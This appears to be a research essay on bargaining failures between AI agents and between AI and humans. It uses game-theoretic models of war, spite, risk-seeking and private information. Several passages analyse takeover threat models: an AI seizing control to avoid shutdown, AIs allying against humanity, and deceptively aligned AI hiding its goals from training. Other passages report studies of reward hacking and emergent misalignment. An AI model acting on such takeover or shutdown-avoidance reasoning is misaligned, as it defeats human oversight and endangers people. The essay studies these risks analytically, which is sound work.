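The closest human parallel is a political leader who starts a war whose losses fall mostly on other people. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A dictator who owns 10% of the national wealth and would keep 30% of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses the way the whole country would. A leader who fears losing office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

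In the model, a war destroys a fraction d of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction g of the loser's. Take a leader with bias b whose country wins with probability q, and let r be the rival's wealth divided by the country's own. Leaving payments aside, this leader wants war if

b × q × g × r > d + (1 − q) × g.

The left side is the expected spoils multiplied by the bias, and the right side is the expected loss. If two countries are equally rich and equally likely to win, with d = 0.1 and g = 0.4, the condition becomes 0.2b > 0.3, so a leader wants war if the bias is above 1.5.

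Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other and the recipient can commit to keeping the peace. If either leader is strongly biased, they may fight. If each country has a wealth of 100, an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 for peace, which is what the country expects to lose in a war. By their formulas, a leader with bias b wants at least 20 − 30/b to keep the peace. This minimum is 5 at a bias of 2 and 10 at a bias of 3, so the two sides can still agree. At a bias of 4 it is 12.5, and no payment between the countries can prevent war, even though both leaders know the odds and can keep their promises.

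Citizens may nevertheless want a biased leader. When one country has a leader with a bias of 3 and the other an unbiased one, the unbiased leader hands over 10 and there is no war. The country with the biased leader is 10 richer, so in equilibrium at least one country chooses a biased leader. Counting the losses in full again puts a leader at a disadvantage. Choosing a biased leader becomes dangerous when circumstances may change afterwards. Suppose the spoils might turn out to be 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%. If 40% is likely enough, a country still does best with a bias of 3. It gets 10 when the spoils are 40% and goes to war when they are 60%. A company that sends an AI agent to negotiate would face a similar temptation, since an agent that ignores harm to bystanders may get better deals.

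AI agents differ from biased leaders because a biased leader still owns part of the country and so always bears some of the destruction. However biased the leader is, he or she won't want a war that is destructive enough compared with its spoils. For an AI agent with w = 0, human losses don't affect the decision to fight, however large they are. In the model, a leader who keeps winning wars also comes to own a larger share of the country, which lowers the bias. Eventually the country has too much to lose and too little to gain from attacking poorer ones. Winning doesn't restrain an AI agent in this way, because it gains resources but no larger stake in people's lives. Citizens also receive some of the spoils of war, whereas bystanders in a fight between AI agents may receive nothing.

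Jackson and Morelli note, however, that even politically biased leaders would not fight wasteful wars if everyone involved could make binding promises and payments, including payments straight to a leader. People who would be harmed by a fight between AI agents could likewise pay the agents to avoid it. In the first row of the table, A runs a 25% risk of a fight for an average gain of 0.0125, while people lose 0.10 on average. If people paid A 0.02 to demand an equal split, both A and the people would be better off. Such payments allow outcomes that the agents could not reach between themselves, so people may be able to prevent even a fight that no deal between the agents could improve on. But people would have to learn of the dispute in time, have something the agents want and be able to trust them to keep the deal. Regularly paying agents not to fight would also reward them for looking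 dangerous.

### Settling with a much stronger AI

In a dispute between an AI and humanity, humans take part in the bargaining from the start, but they may gain little from it. Suppose the AI would win a war with 99% probability, and each side would lose 0.5% of the prize's value by fighting. Every division that both sides prefer to war then gives humans between 0.5% and 1.5% of the prize. If humans need 3% to survive, the AI would rather fight than accept any division that keeps them alive.

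A lottery would do somewhat better. The AI would accept any gamble in which it gives up less than 1.5% of the prize on average, so it would agree to just under an even chance of leaving people the 3% they need. If smaller numbers of people need proportionately less, 1.5% might keep half of humanity alive. Both deals are catastrophes, though far better than a 1% chance of victory. To secure the full 3%, people would have to be able to inflict a loss of at least 0.02 on the AI in a war, four times as much as in the example, or the AI would have to care enough about people that w × h makes up the missing 0.015.

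People may also be able to trade their cooperation for a share of resources. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them a given share only if that share is smaller than the fraction of its output it would lose without their cooperation plus the fraction they could destroy if bargaining failed. The share considered is the one people need to be as well off as they were before AI, which is a higher standard than survival. In the version of the model used for calculations, people whose resources have become 20 times as productive need a twentieth of all resources, or 5%. An AI that could produce 97% of its output without people, and that they could not harm, would never leave them 5%, because it would lose only 3% without their cooperation.

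A peaceful settlement can leave people worse off than before AI existed, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If an AI can take humans' land and energy, or outbid them for these resources, that guarantee may be much less than they used to have. Goldstein and others have mostly compared war with peace, but Mohseni compares peace with the world before AI, which is more useful for anyone deciding whether to build such a system.

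Several writers are more hopeful about coexistence. As Mohseni reports, Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. A related argument is that AI may make the economy so large that humans need only a small share of it. Mohseni accepts that growth reduces the share of resources needed to support humans, but answers that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to support them. The AI could still use any resources humans hold, unless it already has all it wants or can get them elsewhere.

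If an AI's appetite for resources can be satisfied, people lose nothing when talks fail, and Mohseni agrees that they keep what they had. The dispute is therefore largely about whether that appetite has a limit. Mohseni also suggests that looking only at consumption may not be enough, because people may want to remain able to correct the AI. Even an AI with modest appetites would accept correction only if it cared about them to some degree.

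How much care is necessary depends on the same point. Let the AI maximise (1 − α) × its own output + α × human welfare, where α runs from 0 (no care) to 1 (perfect alignment). If the AI doesn't need humans, leaving them a share x costs it κx of output, where κ is its output per unit of resources, and gives humans some welfare u. It prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

α ≥ κx/(κx + u).

The model sets welfare before AI at u = 0.63. With x = 0.05, α must then be at least 0.44 when κ is 10, 0.89 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. Mohseni warns that these figures depend on the units used to measure output and welfare, so only the upward trend is meaningful. Even the trend would disappear if people's needs shrank as fast as the AI's productivity grew. People need land, food and energy, and technology can probably reduce those needs only so far, but nobody knows whether an advanced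 AI would have open-ended goals.

Others hope that trade and law will protect humans. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from continued trade than from attack, though they set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that the most important thing is a law all parties accept, under which humans could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that gains from trade vanish once the AI can replace everything people supply, and that the law would then need an enforcer to remain binding. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome for humans depends on whether it cares about them. Horses and mules are a discouraging precedent, since most of those in America disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

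Much of this argument follows from its assumptions. If resources are scarce, humans add nothing, and the AI doesn't care about them, then trade will not feed them. Mohseni also assumes, without proving it, that AI becomes independent of humans as it grows more capable. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on them. As long as it does, people have something to bargain with, but any deal they make has to bind an AI that will later be stronger.

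*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) illustrates how large an AI's incentive to attack humans could be in a model without bargaining. The AI earns a steady reward and faces a fixed chance at each step that humans will shut it down. It can accept this risk or take control permanently at a one-time loss. Suppose it earns 1 unit per step, values each step at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. Accepting human control is then worth about 50 units, and taking over is worth 99 units minus the loss, so the AI takes over if the loss is less than about 49 units. Human losses matter only if they are included in the AI's loss, and Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one for which that loss is enormous. Saklakov concludes that if the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, conflict is the only equilibrium,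 because humans who foresee an attack will try to strike first.

The model may overstate how hard peace is to reach, because it assumes that humans can't offer the AI anything and that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose the AI would lose 10 units by taking over. Humans could then remove its incentive to do so by cutting the chance of shutdown to below about one in 800 per step, if the AI believed them. Under that settlement, humans would give up most of their power to switch the AI off.

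### Peace at human expense

Two AI agents can also make a deal that ignores people's interests. For example, two agents disputing a river that several towns drink from might divide the water peacefully and use all of it, leaving the towns with none. In the formula for the probability of a fight, h is how much more people lose from a fight than from the deal. If the deal harms them as much as a fight would, h is zero, and A has no reason to prefer the deal for their sake, however much it cares about them. To protect people, an agent has to care about the terms of a deal as well as about avoiding a fight.

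Agents can also settle a dispute by taking people's property. Carthage avoided war with Rome by giving up Sardinia, and the islanders had no part in the bargaining. In the earlier example of agents that disagreed about the odds, A wanted at least 0.55 of the prize and B would concede at most 0.50. If the two could jointly seize resources worth 0.06 from people, they could give A 0.555 and B 0.505, which would satisfy both. People might prefer this to a fight in which they lose 0.4. But agents that can take 0.06 to settle a dispute can presumably also take it when there is no dispute.

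Agents that manage other people's assets can also gain by exchanging those assets at the owners' expense. Jackson and Morelli observe that, on a strict reading of their model, two biased leaders would want to send each other money from their own countries. Suppose two dictators each bear 10% of what their country pays out and keep 30% of what comes in. If each country sends the other 10 units, each dictator loses 1 and gains 3, and the rest of each population ends up 2 units poorer. Jackson and Morelli concede that this may look contrived, but they consider the incentive strong. AI agents trading on behalf of companies or governments could make similar transfers if they gave more weight to money coming in than to money going out.

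AI agents could also cooperate to attack humans. Saklakov notes that misaligned AGIs might join forces against humans or compete with one another, but doesn't work out which is more likely. Jackson and Morelli's example of three equally rich countries suggests when an alliance would be profitable. Suppose each country has a wealth of 100, the stronger side always wins, and d and g are 0.1 and 0.4 as before. In a war between any two, each side has even odds and expects to lose 10, so no unbiased leader wants one. But if two of them attack the third together, each attacker spends 10 and collects 20, while the third country loses 50. If two AI systems and humanity were in these positions, better cooperation between the AI systems would lead to a war against humanity.

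The same logic could work in people's favour. Two countries can protect themselves by joining forces against a third that is twice as rich as either of them, and humans might similarly ally with a weaker AI against a stronger one. Either kind of alliance helps only to the extent that greater strength improves the odds of winning.

In Mohseni's model, competition between AI systems for human partners also increases what humans receive for cooperating, though never beyond what the cooperation is worth to the AI. Competition among humans reduces it. If several groups can supply what an AI needs, they accept less and less until each receives only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, can do well until the AI is almost independent, while the rest of humanity depends on how that group treats them.

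## Agents that want the fight or mind it little

Some agents are hard to settle with because few settlements can give them what they want. Clifton describes two extreme cases. A purely spiteful agent behaves as if its goal were to minimize another agent's utility. An unforgiving agent that can't get its preferred settlement would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept a different one.

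Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, and milder versions of these preferences matter mainly because they make other obstacles to agreement more dangerous.

### How spite shrinks the bargaining range

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. The definition covers a general wish to harm others, hostility towards a particular group, and a vengeful wish to harm those who seem to have done wrong. It excludes agents that punish only to deter.

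To add spite to Fearon's model, let A value its own holdings minus *a* times B's, and let B value its own holdings minus *b* times A's. At *a* = 0, A doesn't care how much B has. At *a* = 1, A would give up almost one unit to make B lose one.

A deal that gives A the share x is worth x − a(1 − x) to A. If the two fight, A expects to hold p − cA and B expects to hold 1 − p − cB, so the fight is worth p − cA − a(1 − p − cB) to A. Comparing the two, A prefers the deal if

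x > p − (cA − a × cB)/(1 + a)

and by the same steps B prefers it if

x < p + (cB − b × cA)/(1 + b).

The gap between these limits is the bargaining range:

width = (1 − ab)(cA + cB)/((1 + a)(1 + b)).

The table shows some values for even odds and costs of 0.1 each.

| A's spite (a) | B's spite (b) | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
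| 1 | 0 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

Macé and colleagues point out that spite can make a fight seem both less costly and more rewarding. Both effects appear in A's limit. The term a × cB is A's satisfaction at B's losses, which offsets part of A's own. Dividing by 1 + a reflects that A values winning more because it also wants to keep the prize from B.

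In the last row, each agent cares only about the difference between its holdings and the other's, so anything that makes one better off makes the other worse off by the same amount. *Conflict isn't Costly* is then true, and making the fight more destructive changes nothing as long as both lose equally. Even when the losses are unequal, no deal is better for both agents than fighting, because the width is zero however much each agent loses.

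The range closes only when a × b reaches 1. If B isn't spiteful, some deal exists however spiteful A is, as long as A gives its own holdings some weight. At a = 9, for example, the range is still 0.02 wide. This supports Clifton's view that costless conflict is an extreme case, since in this model it requires either one agent that wants only the other's loss or two very spiteful agents.

Much weaker spite can still cause fights. At a = b = 0.5, the two agents can reach a deal only if their estimates of A's chances differ by less than 7 percentage points, compared with 20 without spite.

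Spite also makes A take more risks when it doesn't know B's cost. In the earlier final-demand problem, A's cost was 0.1 and B's was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C = 0.2. If A is spiteful and B isn't, the same method gives

probability of a fight = (1 + a − cA/C)/(2 + a).

The probability is 25% at a = 0, 40% at a = 0.5 and 50% at a = 1. In each of these fights, there was a deal that both agents would have preferred.

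A vengeful agent's weight depends on what has happened. Suppose neither agent has any ill will until a malfunction damages A's property and A blames B. If A's weight a then jumps from 0 to 1, the bargaining range halves. If B retaliates, A strikes back, and B's weight also rises to 1, the range disappears. So a fight between vengeful agents can be costly to both when it starts but stop being costly to them once it is under way. People would have the best chance of preventing damage from the fight before either agent attacks.

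Unforgivingness causes no fight if the other agent is willing to give in, but two unforgiving agents may fight if they want different settlements, as the stubborn pair in the first section did. Clifton notes that they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Unforgiving agents can do well because flexible agents give in to them. Clifton cites a simple bargaining model by the economists Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, in which a minority of unforgiving agents can persist if being more rational carries some penalty.

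### Risk-seeking and prizes that nobody can divide

A risk-seeking agent prefers a gamble, such as a war, to a certain payoff equal to the gamble's average. Suppose two agents each value a share x of a prize at x², have even odds of winning, and would destroy a fifth of the prize by fighting. The winner gets 0.8 and the loser nothing, so the fight is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to each. An agent would need a certain share of √0.32, or about 0.57, to do as well without fighting. Two such shares add up to about 1.13, more than the whole prize, so no fixed split gives both agents as much as fighting would.

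But both agents would rather draw lots for the undamaged prize than fight over it. A fair draw is worth 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 to each agent. They would also accept an unfair draw if A's chance of winning were between 32% and 68%. The fight is therefore costly to both agents, even though every fixed compromise would leave at least one of them worse off than fighting.

The remedy for risk-seeking is a fair lottery that both sides will honour. A lottery does no more for the spiteful agents than a fixed split could, because the agents in the spite model value a gamble at its average. For two agents at a = b = 1, no deal helps, and only a change in their preferences would.

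An agent that sees no value in anything less than the whole prize is an extreme case of risk-seeking. The holy site in Clifton's post is such a prize. In a footnote, he denies that a fight over it is inefficient for the two countries. This also conflicts with his appendix, which lists "indivisibility and inability to randomize" among the causes of inefficient outcomes.

Suppose the site is worth 1 to each of two countries, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 0.4 from fighting and 0.5 from drawing lots fairly, so the war is wasteful whenever they can draw lots.

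If the countries can't draw lots, take turns or pay each other, the only peaceful outcomes are that one gets the site or the other does. Before the war, each would rather fight, for an expected 0.4, than let the other have the site and get nothing. No peaceful outcome is better for both than fighting, so the footnote is right about the choice they face. But once one country has won, both would have been better off if the loser had handed over the site without a war. The war was therefore inefficient by the ex post test that Clifton adopts, as the appendix implies.

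The footnote's case should be rare among AI agents, because drawing lots takes little more than a source of random numbers that both sides trust. War is also a gamble, so an agent that refuses on principle to draw lots for something sacred, but accepts the same even odds in a war, must see some value in the fighting itself, perhaps as a matter of honour. Its cost of fighting is then lower than the material damage, and may be negative. Macé and colleagues name risk-seeking and excessive concern for honour or status as other preferences that could make conflict between AI systems more likely.

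### Spite as a way to get better terms

Developers shape an AI system's preferences largely through training, repeatedly adjusting the system to improve its score on some measure. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite. Spite could serve as a commitment device or as a proxy for reward, the system could learn it by imitating people, or it could result from poor generalisation, when the system extends what it has learned to new situations in the wrong way.

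Spite can act as a commitment device, which is something that makes a threat or promise believable. In the spite table, raising *a* from 0 to 1 increased the least that A would accept from 0.40 to 0.50. If B knows this and wants peace, it has to offer more. Training that rewards A for what it obtains could therefore favour spite without rewarding it directly.

The theory comes from work on the evolution of preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, analyse a game in which two players each choose a level of activity, y₁ and y₂. The first player earns

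y₁(m + κy₂ − y₁)

and the second earns the same with the roles reversed. The number m is fixed, and κ measures how much each player's activity helps or hurts the other. Each player cares about its own earnings plus some weight times the other's, and knows the other's weight. An earlier result by the economist Alex Possajennikov shows that evolution settles on a weight of κ/(2 − κ). This is altruistic if κ is positive and spiteful if κ is negative.

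With κ = −1 and m = 10, the players are like two sellers in a market where the price is 10 minus their total output. The stable weight is −1/3, which is spiteful. If neither seller has this weight, each earns 11.1. If only one has it, that seller increases its output from 3.3 to 4 and earns 12, while its rival cuts back to 3 to support the price and earns 9. If both have it, each earns about 9.4. A seller does better with the spiteful weight whichever kind of rival it faces, but both are worse off when both have it than when neither does.

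This depends on each seller knowing what the other wants. If preferences are hidden, spite can't make a rival back down, so it wouldn't evolve for this reason. An agent could also get the same benefit without spite by fixing its output in advance. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once such fixed strategies are allowed, spite is no longer the only stable result.

Another objection is that agents could evolve a "secret handshake". They would recognise and cooperate with their own kind but act spitefully towards everyone else, and so take over a wasteful population. DiGiovanni and colleagues answer that this strategy is complex, and that complexity carries a penalty. In a single game, the penalty also works against spite, because always taking the same action is simpler than reasoning about preferences. Across many games, however, an agent would need a separate fixed action for each. If the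 penalty for each action is large enough, their simulations again favour agents with a general concern, kind or hostile, for how others fare. Developers train general-purpose AI on many different tasks, so the case of many games is probably closer to how such AI is trained, though the model is much simpler than any real training process.

### Rewards for beating others

Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, meaning that it reliably goes along with a high score in training. This can happen whenever a system's success depends on doing better than others.

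In a thought experiment from the 2022 sequence, two AI systems, SmartVault 1 and SmartVault 2, train in a shared environment and report to human overseers. The overseers repeatedly select whichever system scores higher, so each can improve its chances by lowering the other's score. The overseers may not know whether the systems are learning to tell the truth or only to win approval, but in either case selection favours a system that harms whatever earns its rival a high score. Overseers who can't make the systems truthful could therefore still remove one pressure towards hostility by not making them compete. This works only early in training, before the systems understand that they are being trained and start to behave well to protect the goals they already have.

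Evolutionary theory has a close counterpart to the spite model. In 2003, John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz modelled a population in which strategies spread by beating the opponents they meet, rather than the population average as in standard models. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a version in which selection favours an agent's own payoff minus β times its opponent's, with β between 0 and 1. This is A's utility in the spite model, with β in place of a. At β = 1, selection favours agents that act as if only the difference between their payoffs mattered, and two such agents have no bargaining range.

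The pressure to harm rivals weakens as the number of competitors grows. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) gives a rule for N individuals competing for limited places. An individual that loses c by doing harm H to a random rival benefits overall if H/(N − 1) is greater than c. With two competitors, the harm only has to exceed the loss, but with 50 it has to be more than 49 times the loss. Training that pits two systems against each other is therefore much more likely to favour harm than training that ranks a large population.

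Patel and colleagues argue that such harm is selfish rather than spiteful, because whoever inflicts it gains from having weaker rivals. An AI system that harms rivals to raise its rank may stop when nobody ranks it. It would become spiteful only if it started to want the harm for its own sake, and selection for rank alone doesn't guarantee that.

How the score is calculated can matter as much as who competes. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated 50 agents that learned whom to visit and sometimes copied one another. A spiteful agent lowered its own payoff in order to lower the payoff of any agent it met by more. Everyone learned to avoid visiting spiteful agents, so most of the spiteful agents' encounters were their own visits to friendlier agents. Their average payoff per encounter could therefore overtake that of the friendlier agents,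 who kept receiving spiteful visitors.

Spite could spread in this way from a single individual to the whole population. In a simplified version of the model, this required the harm to others to be more than three times the spiteful agent's own loss. But when agents copied those with the highest total payoff rather than the highest average, spite died out, because few others visited the spiteful agents. Developers could therefore favour spite if they select AI systems by average score per encounter, where selecting by total score would not.

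Prejudice may lead to spite only above a certain threshold. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the model, spite is absent in the long run until prejudice reaches a critical level, then rises sharply. Spite is less common in larger populations.

Competition can also encourage risk-seeking. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses tournaments between AI strategies in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. If only the top places bring a reward, a strategy with a 10% chance of scoring 100 and coming first can be a better choice than one that reliably scores 90 and always finishes between tenth and twentieth. Training that keeps only the best performer in each round would create the same incentive.

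### Learning from people and learning the wrong lesson

AI systems that learn from human behaviour may learn spite from it. People often retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Macé and colleagues cite a review of research on revenge, which found that people choosing a punishment pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another. In economic games, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. A system that copies such behaviour closely could come to want revenge for its own sake.

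An AI trying to infer human preferences could also attribute spite to people who don't feel it. Negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, even when a deal could benefit both. Clifton warns that the AI might mistake this error for a wish to see the other side do badly, and adopt that wish.

Poor generalisation could produce spite even if the training examples contain little of it. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under the threat that anyone who cheats will be punished forever. If the threat works, nobody cheats during training, so the punishment is never carried out and training can't correct it if it is excessive. After deployment, a misunderstanding could trigger it for the first time. Training might also instil a simple desire to hurt cheats more easily than a careful policy of punishing only as much as deterrence requires.

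### Experiments on hostile traits

Recent experiments show that training can make language models less cooperative or more hostile, though the link to spite is indirect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, made initially cooperative models opportunistic when they trained with other agents. The resulting models could exploit even advanced commercial models. Another method, Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how other agents learn, trained models to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. The opportunism was selfish rather than spiteful, since a spiteful agent would accept a loss to make the other lose.

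Competition for attention can have other side effects. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* summarises an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to win the approval of an audience simulated by another model. Qwen's messages became more deceptive or inflammatory because such messages pleased the audience, even though nobody had asked for them.

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also make it act maliciously in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on harmless examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The models hacked rewards in new tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways.

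This broader effect does not appear reliably. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 study in which Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used openly available models to try to reproduce an earlier result from the AI company Anthropic. The models consistently learned to hack their rewards on programming problems but became broadly misaligned only in some runs. General malice would probably make an agent mind conflict less, but these studies did not measure how much an agent would sacrifice to hurt a rival.

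A test of envy comes closer to measuring that. *neuralFOMO* (2025) had eight language models allocate points between themselves and an opponent. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose an option that benefited both. The result doesn't show which part of the models' training made them differ.

The most direct way to test whether competitive training makes language models spiteful would be to train them on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then check whether they harm others elsewhere. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had studied this but not yet published the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the centre £74,344 for a related project on whether models are more likely to acquire goals such as spite if their earlier training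 data contains more behaviour consistent with those goals. For now, the case that competitive training has this effect rests mainly on theory.

### Changing the training

Macé and colleagues propose several changes that might be easy enough for developers to adopt. Developers could select systems by their absolute performance, reward them for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke spite so they can penalise it. They could remove examples of spite from the training data and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in conflicts. They could also drop games like Chicken, in which one player's aggression gives the other a reason to back down, because these games can make spite useful as a commitment device.

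Oesterheld suggests that tournament organisers divide the entrants into two groups, letting each strategy play only against the other group and ranking it only within its own. No strategy then gains by harming an opponent. With 40 entrants, however, each would meet 20 opponents instead of 39, so the results would be less informative. Strategies would still compete for the top places in their own group, so the incentive to take risks would remain.

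Developers may be less willing to give up competitive games altogether. *SPIRAL* (2025) has language models play zero-sum games against themselves to improve their reasoning. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing such games with tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception for safety methods that depend on competition, such as Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

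A technique called inoculation prompting has shown some success against emergent misalignment. The training instructions openly ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it on request and not as a general habit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which led work on the technique, reports that Anthropic found it effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that results. These findings don't show whether it would also stop competitive games from producing spite.

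Any of these changes needs a test for spite, and a good one is hard to design. People may sometimes want an AI to punish cheating or risk a fight, so a harmful act doesn't prove that the agent is spiteful. The test would have to show whether the agent punishes to prevent further harm or because it wants the offender to suffer.

A more basic objection is that making an AI less spiteful could make it easier to exploit. In the spite table, suppose B knows A's preferences and makes the final offer. B has to give A just over 0.50 if a = 1, but only just over 0.40 if A has no spite (a = 0). If A works for people, they lose a tenth of the prize when its spite is removed.

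The loss depends on who makes the offer. If A makes the final demand without knowing B's cost, spite at a = 1 doubles how often A fights and leaves it slightly poorer. A demands 0.60, fights half the time and gets 0.50 on average, whereas without spite it demands 0.55, fights a quarter of the time and gets 0.5125.

Macé and colleagues reply that other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have committed to a course of action without considering its spite. They also expect these changes to matter most when alignment has failed, and humans then have less reason to care whether the AI gets a good deal. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

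The first part of this reply also weakens one of the reasons for worrying about spite. If other agents can't see an AI's preferences, spite doesn't bring it better offers, so training doesn't favour spite as a commitment device. If they can see them, training does push towards spite, but reducing it also exposes the AI to exploitation. The case for reducing spite is therefore stronger where the spite comes from relative scoring, imitation or poor generalisation, since these can produce spite even when other agents don't know about it.

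### Whether a misaligned AI's goals can be shaped

If developers fail to give an AI the goals they want, they may not be able to keep it from being spiteful either. Macé and colleagues consider two cases, one where an AI's final goals depend on the order in which it learned things and one where they don't.

If order matters, an AI starts with various rough motivations that help it score well, and these later settle into a more coherent goal. Once the AI understands its situation, it may hide that goal and cooperate with training until it can act freely. To keep such an AI from being spiteful, developers would have to predict which early motivations their training will produce and how they will combine into a final goal. An AI that starts out hostile to its training partners might keep that hostility, lose it or turn it into something else.

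*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers some evidence that early goals can last and that their effects are partly predictable. Brown and Young trained 108 simple agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, training most of the agents on two different targets in succession. They then had the agents choose between pairs of objects, many of which were new to them. The choices were consistent enough that scores assigned to the objects from some of the choices correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

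After training on the second target, the agents were still attracted to features of the first, even those the second lacked. If both targets shared a feature, the agents became more attached to it and learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent ended up wanting. Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that predicted the agents' preferences from their training history, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

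This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to prevent spite by changing early training. But preferring crosses to rings is very different from wanting another agent to fail. The maze agents had no rivals, and they did not understand that they were in training or try to protect their goals from being changed. The experiment is therefore evidence mainly about whether developers can predict early motivations, and much less about what a more capable AI would do with them.

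If order doesn't matter, the final goal depends only on what training rewards and on which solutions the AI's design makes easiest to learn. Developers might then reduce spite by rewarding competition less, even if the AI's goals were wrong in other ways. This would fail if training favoured deceptive alignment, in which an AI with some unrelated goal behaves well only to avoid correction. Such an AI would score equally well under a competitive or a cooperative reward, so changing the reward would change its behaviour during training but not its goal.

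Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned AI. They consider it worth some effort because current knowledge doesn't rule out success and some of the measures require few resources. Removing competitive rewards requires much less precision than giving an AI exactly the right goals, since developers need only avoid one broad kind of preference. Agents with no wish to hurt each other can still end up fighting if they fail to reach a deal that suits them both.

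## Why agents that would all prefer a deal may still fight

According to Clifton, who builds on Fearon, nearly all fights that rational agents would all have preferred to avoid have one of three causes. An agent may have private information about its strength or its willingness to fight. The agents may be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement. Or they may miscoordinate, each acting on a mistaken guess about what the other will do. Advanced AI might be better than people at removing some of these causes, though every method proposed so far has limits.

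### Private information

In the earlier final-demand problem, A risked a fight because it didn't know how much B stood to lose. A may also risk a fight because it doesn't know how strong B is. Suppose each agent would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak and a 25% chance that B is strong. A would have a 70% chance of beating a weak B and a 40% chance of beating a strong B. After subtracting the loss from fighting, a weak B expects 0.2 of the prize from a fight and a strong B expects 0.5.

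A can demand 0.5, which B will accept whether it is weak or strong, or 0.8, which B will accept only if it is weak. If A demands 0.8 and B is strong, they fight and A expects 0.3. B is weak with probability 0.75, so demanding 0.8 brings A 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675 on average. That is more than 0.5, so A demands 0.8, and the two fight a quarter of the time.

A strong B would like to prove its strength. Economists have shown that the possibility of proof can be enough to reveal all private information, a process they call unraveling. Suppose B's chance of winning is 30%, 50% or 70%, all equally likely, and B can show evidence that it can't fake. If B always kept quiet, A would assume the average, 50%, so B gains by showing its evidence if its chance is 70%. Silence then means 30% or 50%, which A treats as 40%, so B also gains by showing its evidence if its chance is 50%. After that, B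 has a reason to keep quiet only if its chance is 30%, so A can infer that chance from B's silence.

Unraveling can fail for several reasons. A may not know whether B has any evidence, or B may lose something by showing it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the party that sees the evidence would use it to give the other side the least it would accept. In some equilibria, the side with the evidence ends up worse off than if it had none. The strong B above is in a similar position. If it proves its strength, A demands 0.5, which leaves B with what it expected from fighting, so even a small loss from disclosing the evidence is enough to keep B quiet.

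The evidence may also reveal a weakness that the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors measuring its army would also learn where the weak point is. Suppose that if A struck B's weak point, A would gain 0.05 and B would lose 0.2, but if A struck the wrong place, A would lose 0.15. A expects to lose 0.05 by guessing, so it doesn't try. If a strong B admits inspectors, A lowers its demand to 0.5 but then strikes the weak point, leaving B with 0.3. B does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, which gives it an expected 0.5.

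DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that agents disclose information only to a counterpart that has committed to an agreement. Each agent delegates its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other agent's device. B's device reveals B's strength only if A's device binds A to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's device reveals nothing and makes the outcome as bad for A as it can.

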